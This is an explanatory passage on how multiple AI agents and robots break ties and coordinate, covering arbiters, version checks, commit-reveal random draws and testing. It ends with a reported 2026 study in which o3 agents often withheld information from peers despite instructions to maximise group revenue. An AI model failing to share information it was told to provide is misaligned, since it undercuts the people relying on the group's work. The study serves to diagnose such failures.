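| Assigned roles | Someone to assign them, and a rule for what each role does | Both agents get the same role, or neither knows what its role requires |
| Exchanged random numbers | A message format and a common rule | The makers use opposite rules, or one agent cheats |
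| Random choices or waiting | A way to notice failure and time to try again | A failed attempt does harm, or the agents' random choices are identical |
| A central arbiter | An authority that every agent can reach and will obey | It stops working, or two arbiters control the same thing |
| Shared written principles | The same text in every agent's instructions | The agents apply it differently, or every available choice is arbitrary |
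| Learning from the partner | Repeated meetings and visible results | They meet only once, or both keep adapting to each other |

Combining remedies can cover the gaps each one leaves. ICE, for instance, assigns roles by default and compares random numbers only if the roles conflict.

For files and task lists, the simplest arbiter is usually the system that stores them. Suppose two agents both open version 7 of a patient schedule. When the first saves its changes, it reports that it started from version 7. The store accepts the changes and creates version 8. The store then rejects the second agent's save because version 7 is no longer the latest. That agent has to read version 8 and apply its changes again. The agents need no convention between them, since each only has to follow the store's rules.

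The second agent may have wasted a lot of work, so agents with long jobs should reserve a file before they start. A reservation needs a time limit, or a crashed agent could block the others forever. A slow agent might then try to save after its reservation has expired, but the version check would still catch the conflict.

An arbiter for robots has to act earlier, because it cannot undo a collision. It could let one robot enter the gap and refuse the other until the first reports that it has left. If that report gets lost, the arbiter should check that the gap is empty before letting the other robot in, rather than rely on a time limit.

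### Who gains from the rule?

A rule can prevent every collision and still favour one company. "First come, first served" favours agents with faster connections to the arbiter, and a rule based on serial numbers favours the maker whose numbers happen to win ties. In the earlier example with two brands of robot, the brand that always waited earned half as much as the other. It still did better than it would have with no rule, so its maker could not credibly threaten to ignore the rule.

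Exchanging random numbers is a fair way to break ties only if the agents draw them at random. An agent that always sent the largest possible number would win almost every time. The devices in an internet call have little reason to cheat, because both need the call to connect, but two delivery robots competing for the last charging point may have more.

A slightly longer exchange makes this kind of cheating useless. Each agent secretly chooses 0 or 1 and sends a scrambled copy of its choice combined with a long random number. The scrambled copy hides the choice and prevents the agent from changing it later. Once both copies have arrived, the agents reveal their choices. The agent with the lower serial number goes first if the choices match, and the other does if they differ. As long as one agent chooses at random, each has an equal chance, whatever the other does. An agent that refuses to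 reveal its choice should lose, since it might otherwise back out whenever it saw that it had lost.

### When everybody follows the same rule

A common rule can also send every agent to the same place. Suppose ten robots need to recharge at the same time and there are ten charging points. If they all follow the rule "take the first free point on the list", nine make a wasted trip. If each chooses at random, they occupy about 6.5 points on average. They fill all ten only if each has a different number from 1 to 10 and goes to the point with that number.

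The rule "go to the least busy point" has the same flaw if the robots all check at once, because they all see the same point as least busy. An arbiter can prevent this by reserving a point for each robot as it asks. Without an arbiter, the robots could choose at random among the free points.

Agents may follow a common rule even if nobody gave them one. Language models from different companies often pick the same option, such as the first item on a list. That can help two agents agree on a file format, but it can also send them both to the same task. Engineers should therefore test each kind of tie separately, and not assume that agents good at choosing the same thing will also be good at choosing different things.

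### Writing and testing a rule

A rule for the robots at the narrow gap could combine several of these remedies. A robot already in the gap continues. If neither is inside, they exchange random numbers and the one with the larger number enters. If a robot gets no valid reply within two seconds, it tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to edge forward or wait. After ten failed rounds, it calls a staff member.

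The rule can be used with an old robot whose maker never heard of it, because a fair coin toss works equally well whatever rule the other robot follows. The robots have to move slowly enough to stop safely whenever both edge forward.

Engineers should test robots from different makers together to find cases where they fail to make the same choice, and test copies of the same robot together to find cases where they fail to make different choices. They should also delay or drop messages, start both robots at the same moment, and give them the same list in different orders.

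Agents may fail a coordination test for reasons other than a tie. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied groups of ten copies of one language model that needed information from each other to complete tasks. The instructions told them to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and a public directory showed who had what, so the obvious best strategy was to ask for what they needed, answer every request and submit finished work at once. Even so, groups of o3 agents completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that followed this strategy.

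To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the simple program's result when a program answered all requests, but only 15% when a program made all the requests and o3 had to answer them. The main problem was therefore o3's frequent failure to send information, which no tie-break rule would fix.

The right remedy depended on why a model did poorly. Explicit written instructions roughly doubled the results of models that had trouble carrying out the strategy. Models that withheld information improved when they earned a small bonus for sharing it.
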